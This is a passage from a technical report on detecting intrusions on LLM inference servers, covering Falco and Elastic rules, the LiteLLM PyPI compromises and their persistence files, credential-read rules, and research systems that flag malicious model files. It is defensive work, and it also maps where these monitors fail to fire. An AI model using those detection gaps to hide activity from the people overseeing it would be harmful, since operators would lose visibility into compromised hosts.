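  and (fd.name startswith "/models/"
    or fd.name contains "/.cache/vllm/"
    or fd.name contains "/.cache/flashinfer/")
  and not proc.cmdline contains "vllm serve"
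  and not proc.acmdline contains "vllm serve"
```

This rule raises false alarms when an engineer copies a model by hand or a separate job downloads one. Both should be rare enough to investigate or cover with an exact exception. The rule cannot match a write by an attacker's code inside the server process or a write from another machine. If 200 hosts load their models from a shared network volume and someone changes a file from a compromised notebook server, the write event occurs on the notebook server, and the inference hosts record only that they read the file.

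The company therefore needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on recording the write. One option is an integrity check, which compares a file's cryptographic hash with a stored value before the server loads the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the value, but not that it was safe then.

For models downloaded from a hub, the company can also pin each model to an exact commit instead of downloading the latest files. Otherwise, anyone who can write to the repository can change what the server loads at its next download. This is a realistic risk, since the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion found user credentials with write access to the site.

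The third option is to mount the directory read-only, which works well for model weights that a separate job has already downloaded. This is harder for a compilation cache, because the server sometimes has to compile again. The company could fill the cache in a build job, record the hashes and then mount the result read-only, but it would have to repeat this at every upgrade. `open_write` matches only successful opens, so the team would need another rule to detect blocked attempts.

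### What survives when a container is replaced

Most container software uses overlayfs, a file system that puts one writable layer on top of the image's read-only layers. Restarting a container in Docker keeps the writable layer, but Kubernetes normally replaces a failed container with a new one, which discards that layer. Most inference containers don't run cron, systemd or an SSH server, so a scheduled task written there would probably never start. The write should still trigger an alert, because serving a model doesn't require it.

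Files written to a mounted host directory remain after the container is deleted, and the host's cron or systemd may run them. A changed file on a shared model volume can reach every machine that loads it. The company could therefore give writes to a mount a higher priority than the same writes to the container's own filesystem.

`/dev/shm`, an area of memory that programs can use like a directory, is easy to overlook. According to Falco, its contents survive a container restart, and it can link a container to the host or to other containers. Inference containers often share the host's `/dev/shm` so that worker processes can exchange data. Falco has a default rule that detects programs run from `/dev/shm`.

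A mount also changes the path that the monitor records. If the host's disk appears in a container as `/host`, its scheduled tasks appear under `/host/etc/cron.d`, and Falco's cron rule won't match because the path no longer begins with `/etc/cron`. The rule above therefore uses `contains`. The Kubernetes audit log can give an earlier warning, and Elastic has a rule that alerts when someone creates a pod with a sensitive host directory attached.

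### Newly written programs and compiled libraries

Falco's default rule "Drop and execute new binary in container" alerts only when a process starts from a program file that was not in the container's image. The rule works only with overlayfs, because Falco recognises such files by their place in the writable layer. It doesn't cover programs stored on mounted volumes, which are outside that layer.

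On a cold start, FlashInfer fills its cache by running Ninja, the shell and the compiler, which all come from the image, so starting them does not match the rule. The compiler produces a shared library, which the server opens and maps into its own memory as executable code. Loading the library starts no new program and produces no `execve` event, so **the rule doesn't count it as execution, even though the library's code runs**. The rule therefore raises no alert during normal compilation, but it would also raise none if the server loaded a malicious library from the same cache.

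A monitor can detect a library load as a file read. Falco has a rule for the backdoor found in 2024 in liblzma, a compression library, that alerts when the SSH server opens a file with one of the two backdoored version numbers in its name. This works because defenders know which versions are bad. A rule that alerts on any library read from FlashInfer's cache would fire at every normal start, so that cache still needs the integrity check or read-only mount.

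According to Falco, engineers who debug a running container often cause false alarms under the drop-and-execute rule. Installing a Python environment at start-up could also cause them. Falco provides a list for exempting whole images, but exempting the inference image would turn off the rule where the company most needs it. An exception for one program at one path would leave the rest of the container covered.

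### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered releases of LiteLLM, a model gateway, on PyPI, Python's public package index. StepSecurity decoded the malicious code in both. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which ran whenever Python started. The package's file list included it with a correct hash, so checking the installation against that list would not have flagged it. In version 1.82.7, the same code was in an ordinary module, `proxy_server.py`, and ran only when a program loaded that module.

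After collecting credentials, the code wrote two files to keep its access: a script, `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py`, and a systemd service file that started it under the name "System Telemetry Service". Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) lists the service file as `~/.config/systemd/user/sysmon.service`. The service did not need root access. About every 50 minutes, the script queried the attackers' server for the address of a program, which it could save as `/tmp/pglog` and run.

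If the code found a Kubernetes token with enough permissions, it created a privileged pod on every machine in the cluster. Each pod mounted the machine's disk at `/host`, wrote the same script there and registered it as a service. Deleting the infected container would not have removed these copies.

StepSecurity also ran the package in a test environment and describes the connections and processes from that run. The file paths come from the decoded code, so the table shows which rules would match if the code completed each step.

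| Step | Falco's published rules | The three file rules above |
|---|---|---|
| pip writes `litellm_init.pth` | No match from the persistence rules discussed | **Match**, if someone installs the package in a running inference container |
| pip writes the altered `proxy_server.py` | No match from the persistence rules discussed | No match |
| The code writes `sysmon.py` | Possible match from an optional rule for `/root`, if the process runs as root | No match |
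| The code writes `sysmon.service` | Possible match from the same optional rule | **Match** |
| The script runs `/tmp/pglog` | "Drop and execute" matches, but only in a container | No match |
| The code creates a privileged pod | An optional rule for privileged containers matches | No match |
| The pod writes `sysmon.py` under `/host` and registers the service | No match from the shell-file, cron or SSH-key rules | Possible match when it registers the service |

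Of the Falco rules in the table, only "Drop and execute" loads by default, and it might well not have fired. It applies only to programs running in containers, and the script depends on systemd, which most containers do not run. To detect the change to `proxy_server.py`, the Python rule would have to cover every `.py` file in the package directory, which is practical only where nobody installs packages in running containers.

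PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the altered releases in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them, though not every download necessarily infected a machine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be roughly 3,000 a minute, well above the package's usual total of about 1,700. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations fetched the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because it pinned its dependencies.

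### The same package, seven months later

Datadog published a search for the exact files used in March, which should raise hardly any false alarms but would have missed the next compromise of the same package. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how this version placed `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py` in `site-packages`. `sitecustomize.py` started a background process that stole credentials again every hour and fetched more code. The more general Python rule would have matched two of the three files if pip had written them in a running inference container.

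Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the Docker tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images for part of that day. A container started from one of these images already had the files, so a rule that matches file writes would not have detected them. "Drop and execute" would have treated any program in the image as legitimate. A valid signature would not have been enough to show that the image was safe either, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the release.

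An operator who had pinned an earlier image by its digest, a hash of its contents, would not have received the new one automatically. PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. That would have avoided both compromises, since PyPI withdrew the packages within hours, but urgent security fixes need an exception. Before any host runs a new image, the company can compare the Python start-up files in it with those in the previous image.

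## How can a rule tell credential theft from credentials the server needs?

The altered LiteLLM releases collected credentials before writing any files to maintain access. Reading a credential changes nothing on disk, so a rule about file writes cannot match it. A rule about reads has to allow for legitimate use, because a healthy server may read a Hub token or request cloud keys every time it starts. A theft may involve the same credential, but often the process reading it is not one that normally does, or the read happens at an unusual time.

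### Who reads which credential, and when

Kubernetes gives the programs in a pod an identity called a service account. By default, it places a token for that identity in a file in each container. Some clusters add a second file with a token that a program can exchange for cloud credentials. The table lists these and the other credentials common on inference hosts.

| Credential | Expected reader | Expected time | Suspicious reader |
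|---|---|---|---|
| Hub token in `~/.cache/huggingface/token` | The server or a separate download job | Model download; loading an adapter from the Hub | A shell or other child process; the server hours later, with no adapter to load |
| Cloud storage keys in a file, such as `~/.aws/credentials` | The process that downloads the model | Model download | Any other process |
| Kubernetes service-account token | Usually none; a component that manages the cluster, if there is one | Start-up, then at intervals | The server or its children |
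| Cloud identity token in a file | The process that downloads from cloud storage | Download, and renewal of expired keys | Any other process |
| Environment variables, through `/proc/*/environ` | Usually none; sometimes a monitoring agent | Varies | The server, a script or a shell |
| Temporary keys from the metadata service | A process that uses the machine's cloud role | Download, and renewal of expired keys | A new child process; a server with no further need for cloud storage |

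vLLM does not need the Kubernetes API to answer requests, so in most inference containers no process should read the service-account token. Elastic's *Service Account Token or Certificate Read Detected via Defend for Containers* (2026), a detection rule with a guide for analysts, recommends turning off the automatic token for pods that don't use the API. An intruder in such a pod would have no token to steal.

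The Hub token may not be in a file, because Hugging Face's client checks the `HF_TOKEN` variable first. A University of Virginia guide lists the variable as the best method for servers and Docker.

Passing a token in an environment variable is convenient for operators but harder to monitor than storing it in a file. The monitor can record a file read, but reading a variable from memory produces no event. A child process also normally starts with a copy of its parent's variables, so code that runs as a child of the server already has the token, and the monitor can record only that the child started.

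### A rule that combines path, process and time

Falco's default rule "Read sensitive file trusted after startup" alerts when a known server program opens a sensitive file more than five seconds after starting. According to Falco, trusted programs might read such files at start-up to load their initial state, but not afterwards.

As published, the rule covers none of the credentials in the table. In Falco's 2023 rules file, "sensitive" means a few files under `/etc` that control passwords and logins, and the known servers are web servers, databases, Docker and SSH. The Falco project says these files may matter less in containers and recommends custom rules for the credentials an application uses.

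Suppose some of the invented company's hosts download their model from the Hub and keep the token in a file. The company could write this rule:

```yaml
- macro: server_loading_model
  condition: >
    container.duration < 3600000000000
    and (proc.cmdline contains "vllm serve"
      or (proc.pcmdline contains "vllm serve"
        and proc.args contains "multiprocessing.spawn"))

- rule: Unexpected read of Hub token
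  desc: A process other than a loading server opened the Hub token
  condition: >
    open_read and container
    and container.image.repository in (inference_images)
    and fd.name endswith "/.cache/huggingface/token"
    and not server_loading_model
  output: >
    Hub token read | file=%fd.name command=%proc.cmdline
    parent=%proc.pcmdline image=%container.image.repository
  priority: WARNING
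```

The macro describes the only reads the company expects, which come from vLLM's main process or its engine within an hour of the container's start. The text `multiprocessing.spawn` comes from the standard Python code that starts the engine. On a host with several GPUs, the engine may start workers, and the macro would need another clause for them.

Twenty seconds after the container starts, vLLM opens the token file to download its model. The path matches the rule, but the exception also applies, so Falco raises no alert. Two hours later, the server starts a Python script that opens the same file. The script's command line fits neither description in the macro, and the hour has passed, so Falco raises an alert. The output shows the script's command and its parent, so the analyst can see that the script came from vLLM.

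The rule would also have caught the script in the first minute, because the exception requires both the right process and the right time. An exception based only on the reading process's age would have allowed the script whenever it ran. As with the one-hour rule for child processes, restarting vLLM inside an old container will raise a false alarm.

The rule would also trigger on legitimate reads when an engineer runs a Hub command in the container or an administrator loads an adapter from the Hub while the server is running. The server's request log can confirm an adapter load. Whether a single read that triggers the rule should go straight to an analyst depends on what else the company monitors.

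### What Elastic's rule can detect on Linux

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) omits Python, vLLM, SGLang and Triton Inference Server from its list of about twenty AI programs, although its name suggests that it covers the same problem. The list resembles the one in Elastic's compiler rule.

The file list contains browser password stores, shell configuration files and several cloud credential files. Most entries are bare file names, so `credentials` matches Amazon's file in `~/.aws` and any other file of that name. The query omits SSH private keys, although the rule's description mentions them. It also omits the Hub token, the Kubernetes token and `/proc/*/environ`. The rule's only exception concerns a Windows file called `Local State`, so no exceptions apply on Linux.

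The query covers opening, creating and modifying files, but according to the rule's documentation, only creation events are available on Linux, and access events are "not yet implemented". If Ollama opens an existing `~/.aws/credentials` file on a Linux host, the rule cannot alert because it receives no event. It could match only if a listed program created a new file with one of the listed names, such as a `.bashrc` where none existed. Taken literally, the documentation means that a change to an existing `.bashrc` would also go undetected.

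The note remained in the revision of 25 September 2026. Version 4 of Elastic's rule has the same note but a different list of programs, so Elastic has edited the query without removing the limit. Documentation can lag behind software, but a team can check its own installation by having a listed program read a dummy credential file.

Elastic's article on the Hugging Face intrusion recommends this rule for detecting credential theft on Linux workers and AI hosts, but the rule's documentation contradicts that advice. On Linux, the rule could not have matched the worker's file reads, even if the worker's program had been on the list.

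### Container rules for service-account tokens

Elastic's separate monitor for Kubernetes, Defend for Containers, has a similar limit. Groenewoud's *Linux & Cloud Detection Engineering*, which describes a beta version, explains that the monitor deliberately records a file being opened only if the process requests write access. This reduces noise but also hides searches for service-account tokens and for `.env` files, which often contain secrets. Elastic's *Kubelet Certificate File Access Detected via Defend for Containers* described the same limit in February 2026.

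Elastic's service-account rule matches either a process opening the token file or a command such as `cat` or `less` with the token's path among its arguments. In both cases, the process must be attached to a terminal. The monitor does not record ordinary reads, so in practice only the second condition works, and it mostly detects a person typing a command. Elastic's main example of a false alarm is an engineer troubleshooting a container. Like Falco's terminal rule, the rule would normally miss code that an attacker injects into a server.

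A third Elastic rule, *Kubernetes and Cloud Credential Path Access via Process Arguments*, does not require a terminal. It matches newly started programs whose arguments include one of a long list of Kubernetes, cloud and SSH credential paths. The program must also be a file-reading tool, an interpreter such as Python, or a program stored in a temporary or home directory. The rule does not need file events, but it cannot match a program that opens a credential file without naming it on the command line.

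Datadog's rule *Unfamiliar process accessed Kubernetes pod service account token* learned which processes usually read the token and alerted when a new one read it. Datadog scheduled the rule for deprecation in May 2025.

| Published rule | Credentials covered | Readers covered | Main limit on an inference host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco: trusted program after start-up | Password and login files under `/etc` | Listed servers after five seconds | Covers no inference server |
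| Falco: untrusted program | The same files | Any program without an exception | Covers no Hub, cloud or Kubernetes credential |
| Falco: environment variables | `/proc/*/environ` | Almost any process in a container | Not loaded by default |
| Elastic: GenAI process | Browser and cloud credential files | Listed AI programs | No reads recorded on Linux |
| Elastic: service-account token | Kubernetes token and certificate | Processes with a terminal | Ordinary file reads not recorded |
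| Elastic: process arguments | Kubernetes, cloud and SSH files | File tools, interpreters and programs in certain directories | Path must be in the arguments |

None of these rules lists the Hub's token file. Falco can record the necessary file reads, but its published rules cover few of the files that matter on an inference host. Elastic's rules list more of those files, but Elastic records few file reads on Linux. A team that runs Falco could therefore copy the paths from Elastic's process-argument rule into its own Falco rules, add the Hub token, and write an exception for each legitimate reader.

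### Should connections to the metadata service be zero?

A request for temporary cloud keys is a network connection, so no file rule applies. Falco has two rules for containers that contact `169.254.169.254`, the usual address of the metadata service. Falco classifies both as "incubating", so a standard installation does not include them.

Installing these rules may not be enough. The Amazon version exempts approved containers, and in Falco's documentation for version 0.43, the default setting approves every container. With that setting, the rule can never fire. The general version uses a different exception, which the team should also check. Some of Amazon's container services provide credentials at another address, `169.254.170.2`, for which Sysdig has a separate rule.

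Sysdig advises expecting no connections from inference processes to internal addresses, including metadata, private and loopback addresses. (Programs on the same machine can connect to each other through a loopback address.) This advice is too strict for many healthy servers, including some without a local Redis cache or database.

The same Sysdig article describes machines whose cloud roles give access to model files in Amazon's S3 storage. A server that downloads its model with such a role must first get temporary keys, normally from the metadata service. The keys expire, so the server requests new ones if it keeps using S3. For this kind of host, expecting zero key requests is wrong during loading and may be wrong later.

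Private and loopback connections are even more common. vLLM's worker processes can coordinate over network connections, within one machine or between several. Even looking up the Hub's address can trigger the rule, because Kubernetes clusters usually run their name service at a private address, and Docker's built-in one uses a loopback address. In Falco, a rule meant to detect loopback connections may miss them if it relies on the definition of an outbound connection in the *default macros*, which has a clause meant to exclude loopback addresses.

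Some hosts can reasonably be expected never to contact the metadata service. If a separate job downloads the model and the server never uses cloud storage, any contact should trigger an alert. If the server downloads its own model, the company can reuse the exception from the Hub token rule and alert on contact by any other process or after the first hour. A server that reads from S3 throughout the day will keep contacting the service to renew its keys, and a rule on connections can't distinguish those requests from an attacker's because the event contains the address but not the request.

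Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's cloud metadata service, the most worthwhile protection against attacks like the one on LMDeploy. Under IMDSv2, a program must obtain a session token with a PUT request before it can ask for keys. The LMDeploy flaw allowed only simple GET requests, so an attacker could not have used it to obtain the token. IMDSv2 does not stop an attacker who can run code on the host, because that code can send both requests.

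Sysdig also recommends limiting the service's replies to one network hop, which keeps them from reaching containers on Docker's default network. The limit would also cut off a healthy server that gets its keys from the service. An operator can instead give that server its own cloud identity through a token file, which also lets Falco record when the file is read.

### When the server itself does the reading

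When the Hugging Face worker exposed its own `/proc/self/environ`, only the path was unusual, not the process. Falco's rule for environment variables uses a wildcard that covers both this path and `/proc/1/environ`, which attackers read in Microsoft's LiteLLM case.

A different default Falco rule covers some attacks in which a user's input changes the path that a server opens. It matches attempts to reach SSH keys or files under `/etc` through a path that repeatedly steps up to a parent directory. It also matches failed attempts, so it can warn before an attacker succeeds. It does not cover the Hub or Kubernetes tokens.

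Detection is harder when an attacker makes the server read a credential that it normally reads. The path and the process match a legitimate read, so a rule can detect the attack only by its timing. On the company's hosts, the Hub token rule would match if vLLM opened the token after two hours. During loading, the malicious read and the legitimate one could produce identical events.

If the secret is already in the server's memory, an attacker may be able to make the server include it in a reply, and no rule about process or file activity can detect that.

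The company can reduce what an attacker would gain from such an attack. A separate job can hold the Hub token and download the model, so the server never receives the token. If the server must download its own model, the company can restrict what the token can do. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes "fine-grained" tokens that work only for chosen resources, such as one model, and suggests them for production. The company could also remove the token file once loading finishes, but it would have to restore the file before the server could download anything else that requires the token.

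### Detecting a stolen credential in use

A theft that leaves no trace on the host may still be detectable when someone uses the credential. The Kubernetes audit log can record each request to the cluster's API and the identity that made it. An inference server's service account normally makes few requests or none. If it starts reading secrets, opening sessions in other pods, creating workloads or changing permissions, those requests are much stronger evidence of theft than a file read. Elastic also recommends checking whether the request came from the pod's own address.

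After the agents at Hugging Face took over a worker, they read its service-account token and then, according to Elastic, asked the API what their identity was allowed to do. They also requested tokens for other identities. Elastic's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* notes that issuing a new token this way involves no file read. An intruder may use this method to get a token for a more powerful account, including one linked to a cloud role. The audit log can show the request, but Elastic warns that new automation and platform software legitimately make similar requests.

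Elastic's *Service Account Token or Certificate Access Followed by Kubernetes API Request* matches a token access in a container followed by a request to the API. Together, the two events are stronger evidence than either alone. However, the rule relies on file events from Defend for Containers to detect the token access, so the limit on recording reads probably affects it too.

CloudTrail, which logs calls to Amazon's services, is the main record of how Amazon credentials are used. Intruders often begin with `GetCallerIdentity`, a call that returns the identity behind a set of keys. Elastic has rules that detect an identity making this call for the first time, a machine's role making it from an unfamiliar network, and one temporary credential used from several addresses. Calls made with an inference host's keys should normally come from the host's address or that of the company's network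 gateway. A call from an outside address is therefore strong evidence of theft, but if an intruder uses the keys from the compromised host, the calls will come from the expected address.

The company has to configure both logs in advance. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service does not save audit logs until the operator turns them on. CloudTrail does not record reads of individual files in S3 by default, so an intruder could download the company's model weights with stolen keys without leaving an entry for each file. To record those downloads, the company has to switch on S3 "data events", which cost extra.

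Neither log records the use of a stolen Hub token, because requests made with it go to Hugging Face. If an unexpected process has read the token, the company should replace it without waiting for signs of misuse.

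## Do profiles of normal behaviour work better than lists of bad behaviour?

Most of the rules so far name an action that suggests an intrusion, such as a shell started under the server process or a write to a start-up file. A team can also describe what a healthy server does and raise an alert on everything else. In checks of individual model files, a short list of expected actions raised no false alarms on almost 78,000 public models. An inference host does much more than load one model, though, so its profile is easier to keep accurate if it covers only a few kinds of event, such as process starts after loading.

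### Three ways to judge the same event

Suppose an inference server starts gcc. A list of suspicious actions triggers an alert if it includes compilers, as Elastic's rule for AI programs does. An allowlist contains expected actions that a person has approved, and it triggers an alert unless gcc is on it. For a learned profile, software records the server's activity for a while to create a baseline. The profile triggers an alert if gcc is not in the baseline, or if the new activity as a whole differs too much from it.

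A list of suspicious actions misses any attack that its author didn't foresee. An allowlist or a learned profile may catch that attack, but it also raises a false alarm when healthy software does something new, which can happen at every upgrade on an inference host.

Many rules mix these designs. The invented company's shell rule lists a suspicious action but allows known build commands. Its one-hour rule is close to a pure allowlist, because it alerts on any new program below vLLM except the launcher's scripts and one health-check command.

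### Short sequences of system calls

Profiling a program by its system calls goes back to *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996), which compares the approach to the way an immune system tells the body's own cells from foreign ones. For each system call, the method records which calls normally follow it within the next few, and it ignores the calls' arguments and timing.

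One of their examples starts from a normal trace of eight calls: `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open`, `getrlimit`, `mmap`, `close`. For each call, the method records which calls come one, two and three places later. The call directly after `open`, for instance, may be `read` or `getrlimit`. If a new trace has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its pairs are missing from the record, including an `open` directly followed by another `open`. A trace of L calls, compared up to k places ahead, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

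The researchers tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. Sending 112 artificial messages that varied in length, content and handling produced more than 1.5 million system calls. The record needed only about 1,500 entries for windows of six calls. When they compared other programs with sendmail's record, roughly 5 to 32% of the pairs did not match. The method also detected several known intrusions through sendmail and the printing program lpr.

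Sendmail's normal messages produced no mismatches because the researchers had kept sending them and adding every mismatch to the record, so this result is little evidence about false alarms. The researchers also expected each record to fit only one software version, configuration and pattern of use, and they repeated the messages for each variant of the operating system and of sendmail's configuration.

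Ignoring arguments keeps the record compact but hides differences that matter on an inference host. A server makes much the same calls when it reads its model weights as when it reads a credential. The first thefts at Hugging Face, in which a worker opened an unusual file and returned its contents, might therefore have matched a normal sequence. Later critics objected mainly that the method raised false alarms and could be evaded.

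### Lists of suspicious calls, with and without context

Casey and colleagues took the opposite approach with model files in 2024. Their system, ModelTracer, watches a model's Python activity and system calls and flags anything on a short fixed list. This is the earlier system discussed in the first section. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

That figure is a share of alerts, not of harmless models. When Digregorio and colleagues ran ModelTracer on 334 model files, it wrongly flagged only one, or about 0.4% of the harmless ones. The two results are compatible if malicious models are rare. If about one model in 1,000 were malicious, that false-positive rate and the 71% recall from the same test would make 84% of alerts false. A rate based on a single false alarm is very rough, but it shows how a list can look precise on a balanced test set and still produce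 mostly false alarms on a public hub.

ModelTracer also missed 17 of the 59 files that Digregorio and colleagues considered harmful. Its list covers connections, new programs and changed permissions, so it can miss an attack that only reads or writes files.

ModelShield, built by Ali and Case, also uses a list of bad behaviour, but with far more context. Each of its 195 patterns is a series of steps. One pattern for credential theft matches only if a process opens a file such as an SSH private key, reads it, connects to an outside address and then sends data over that connection. Opening the key is not enough to match, because frameworks sometimes access sensitive paths for harmless reasons. For some patterns, ModelShield also checks that the amount of data sent is plausible given the amount read.

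ModelShield also identifies which system calls belong to the model. It wraps framework functions such as `torch.load` so that calling one first labels the current thread with an identifier and a phase, either loading or inference. An eBPF program in the kernel attaches this label to every system call the thread makes and copies it to any thread or process the thread starts. ModelShield can then leave out activity that the framework's environment produces by itself.

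As the table in the first section showed, ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign files and detected 47 of 84 malicious ones. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 252 files is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Most of the missed files did nothing recognisably harmful when they ran. Five other missed files lacked packages they needed. After Ali and Case installed the packages, ModelShield detected all five, bringing its total to 52.

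Ali and Case stress that ModelShield flagged every malicious pattern it observed. This is a fair defence of the classifier, but anyone trying to keep dangerous files off a host still has to deal with payloads that did not run during the test. A static scanner such as ModelScan can find some of these, and Ali and Case recommend using one alongside ModelShield.

A further test compared the two methods on 10,000 models from public hubs. Four static scanners together flagged 565 models, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, so 98.6% of the flagged models were harmless. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Two of the others crashed the framework before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but took no further harmful step. Eight models are too few to estimate recall well, since detecting five of them is compatible with a recall of anywhere from about 24% to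 91%. The comparison also can't count malicious models that every tool missed.

In a separate test, ModelShield detected all 29 published variants of disguised payloads, while none of the static scanners detected them all.

A list of bad behaviour has to grow as attacks change. Ali and Case gave the language model GPT-5.5 the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as benign. GPT-5.5 found one that ran a harmless system utility through code hidden in a pickle file, and the researchers added a pattern for this behaviour. GPT-5.5 also confidently labelled at least one benign model malicious, so a person still had to check its suggestions.

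### Learning a profile from popular models

*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) presents DynaHug, a system that learns a separate profile for each kind of task, such as text generation. DynaHug loads each model in a container and counts how often each system call occurs. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the counts from benign models, and DynaHug flags any later model whose counts fall outside it.

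The researchers started with the 2,000 most-liked PyTorch models for each task. The table shows how the profiles performed on other models. Most of the malicious models were benign ones that the researchers had injected with malicious code.

| Task | Benign models flagged | Real malicious models found | Injected models found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 |
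| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 |

The false-positive rate ranges from 0.05% to 1.4% across tasks, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee an equally good result on another. The recall figures are also somewhat optimistic because, although the profile itself comes from benign models, Nambiar and colleagues chose the classifier's settings using malicious ones, apparently including 12 of the 25 real examples for text generation.

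Adding detail to the profile increased false alarms. When the researchers included pairs of consecutive calls, a short version of the sequences that Forrest and colleagues used, false alarms on text-generation models rose from 1 to 33. Adding the process that made each call raised them to 51, but the classifier missed only one malicious model instead of 14. A more detailed profile gives a benign model more ways to look unusual. Because almost all models on a hub are benign, the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra detections.

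The profile is also hard for an analyst to interpret. The counts of `set_robust_list`, `clone` and `futex` calls contributed most to a malicious verdict. Programs use these calls to create and coordinate processes and threads. An unusual number of them may come from an injected command, but the analyst can't tell from the count which command or file was involved.

When Ali and Case tried DynaHug on the 336 files they had used for ModelShield, it flagged all of them, including the 252 benign ones. They attribute this to DynaHug's profile, which came from text-generation models, while many of the test files came from other tasks and libraries.

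The change of machine may also have mattered. Nambiar and colleagues warn that system-call logs vary with the hardware and software environment, so they ran everything in a fixed container. In that environment, a single profile for all tasks wrongly flagged 9 of 200 benign models, against 4 to 7 for the separate profiles, so mixing tasks did little harm there. In another of Ali and Case's tests, DynaHug gave every file it could load the same score, including a benign PyTorch model. That result would be expected if everything on the new machine fell outside the profile, but the tests don't separate the two explanations. Either way, a team that adopts a learned profile should expect to retrain it on its own hosts.

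### Approving each expected action

Digregorio and colleagues observed that a model file is more like an input to a framework than an independent program. Two PyTorch models load through the same PyTorch code, whereas two text editors may reasonably use quite different files. The researchers therefore wrote one allowlist for each combination of framework and phase. Their design is called MOAT, and the version they built and tested is called RE-MOAT.

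RE-MOAT translates each system call and its arguments into an action. For example, `clone` can start a thread or a process, which count as different actions. RE-MOAT then checks whether the action is on the allowlist for the current phase. The five allowlists have 4 to 21 entries each, with 27 distinct entries in all.

The list of allowed actions for loading PyTorch models lets the process read files in the Python environment and the model's folder, and write to PyTorch's temporary loading paths. The process may also print messages, change its own state and check the time. Opening a network connection or running another program is not on the list, so either is a violation. The list for Keras is slightly wider and includes running `uname`, which reports the operating system's name and version.

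To build the lists, the researchers ran 600 benign models they had generated and about 1,000 from the Hugging Face Hub. Software proposed the entries, and an analyst had to approve each one. The analyst assumed the model could not be trusted and checked whether an attacker could abuse the entry. If allowing a whole directory was too permissive, the entry had to name individual files. Each decision took between ten minutes and three hours. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could cover a new framework in one or two working days.

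RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, although none of its entries described an attack. It then flagged 23 of 77,974 model files from the Hub, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious.

The paper's results section reports a measured false-positive rate of 0%, but the abstract's phrase "close-to-zero" better describes what the researchers can infer from that result. By the rule of three, a run of this size without a false alarm supports a true rate below about 1 in 26,000 if the files behave independently. Many of them share the same framework code, so the real uncertainty is larger.

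The run covered only loading, and the researchers excluded 10,815 files that needed additional packages. Those models are the most likely to do something the allowlists don't expect. Nobody inspected the files that RE-MOAT passed, so the run doesn't measure recall.

On the smaller comparison set of 334 files, RE-MOAT again raised no false alarms. It missed 21 of the 80 files originally labelled malicious, but none that met the researchers' own definition of malicious. Eighteen of those 21 only print a message. One fails with a syntax error, another compiles code without running it, and the last tries to run a script that isn't there.

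### Four systems on nearly the same files

The tests on this collection allow a fairly direct comparison of the designs. Digregorio and colleagues tested ModelTracer and RE-MOAT, and Ali and Case tested the other two. The table uses the collection's original labels, except for a few files that Digregorio and colleagues removed or corrected, so the totals differ slightly.

| System | Design | Benign files flagged | Malicious files found |
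|---|---|---:|---:|
| ModelTracer | Fixed list of suspicious calls | 1 of 254 | 42 of 80 |
| ModelShield | 195 patterns of bad behaviour | 0 of 252 | 47 of 84; 52 with added packages |
| RE-MOAT | Allowlist for each framework and phase | 0 of 254 | 59 of 80 |
| DynaHug | Profile learned from text-generation models | 252 of 252 | 84 of 84 |

RE-MOAT has the best combination of results, but its lead over ModelShield is smaller than it looks. The researchers had removed three Windows files, which neither system could have run, and had installed every package the models needed. One real difference is that ModelShield passed four files that write to unimportant locations, because such writes match none of its patterns for harmful behaviour. These four are not among the 21 files RE-MOAT missed, presumably because its allowlist permits writes only in PyTorch's temporary paths.

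The usefulness of those four detections depends on the purpose. A hub that screens uploads would want to know if a model writes files it doesn't need to. On a live server, legitimate software writes to several caches, so equally strict rules would cause false alarms unless someone approved each cache first.

The two systems without false alarms have opposite designs, but both take into account the phase of the model's life and avoid attributing unrelated start-up activity to the model. ModelTracer does neither, and its one false alarm came from a package that opened a socket while the model was loading. DynaHug's profile of normal behaviour mixes the model's activity with everything else in the environment. These comparisons suggest that knowing the phase and source of an event matters at least as much as whether the list describes good or bad behaviour.

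### How much of this applies to a live host?

All four systems load one file in a controlled run and decide whether that file is malicious. On a live host, an intruder may get in through a web request or a stolen login, with no malicious model involved. The server also handles requests and coordinates its workers while it loads or runs the model. RE-MOAT's PyTorch list would treat both the compilers that vLLM launches on a cold start and the network connections between its workers as violations.

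RE-MOAT avoids much of this activity by finishing imports and other initialisation before tracing starts. A monitor on a live host can't start tracing at such a clean point unless the server reports when each phase begins. ModelShield gets this information by wrapping the framework's functions. To do the same in production, an operator would have to add wrappers to the inference server and keep them working through upgrades. The company's one-hour rule uses the container's age, which is a much cruder signal but needs no change to the server.

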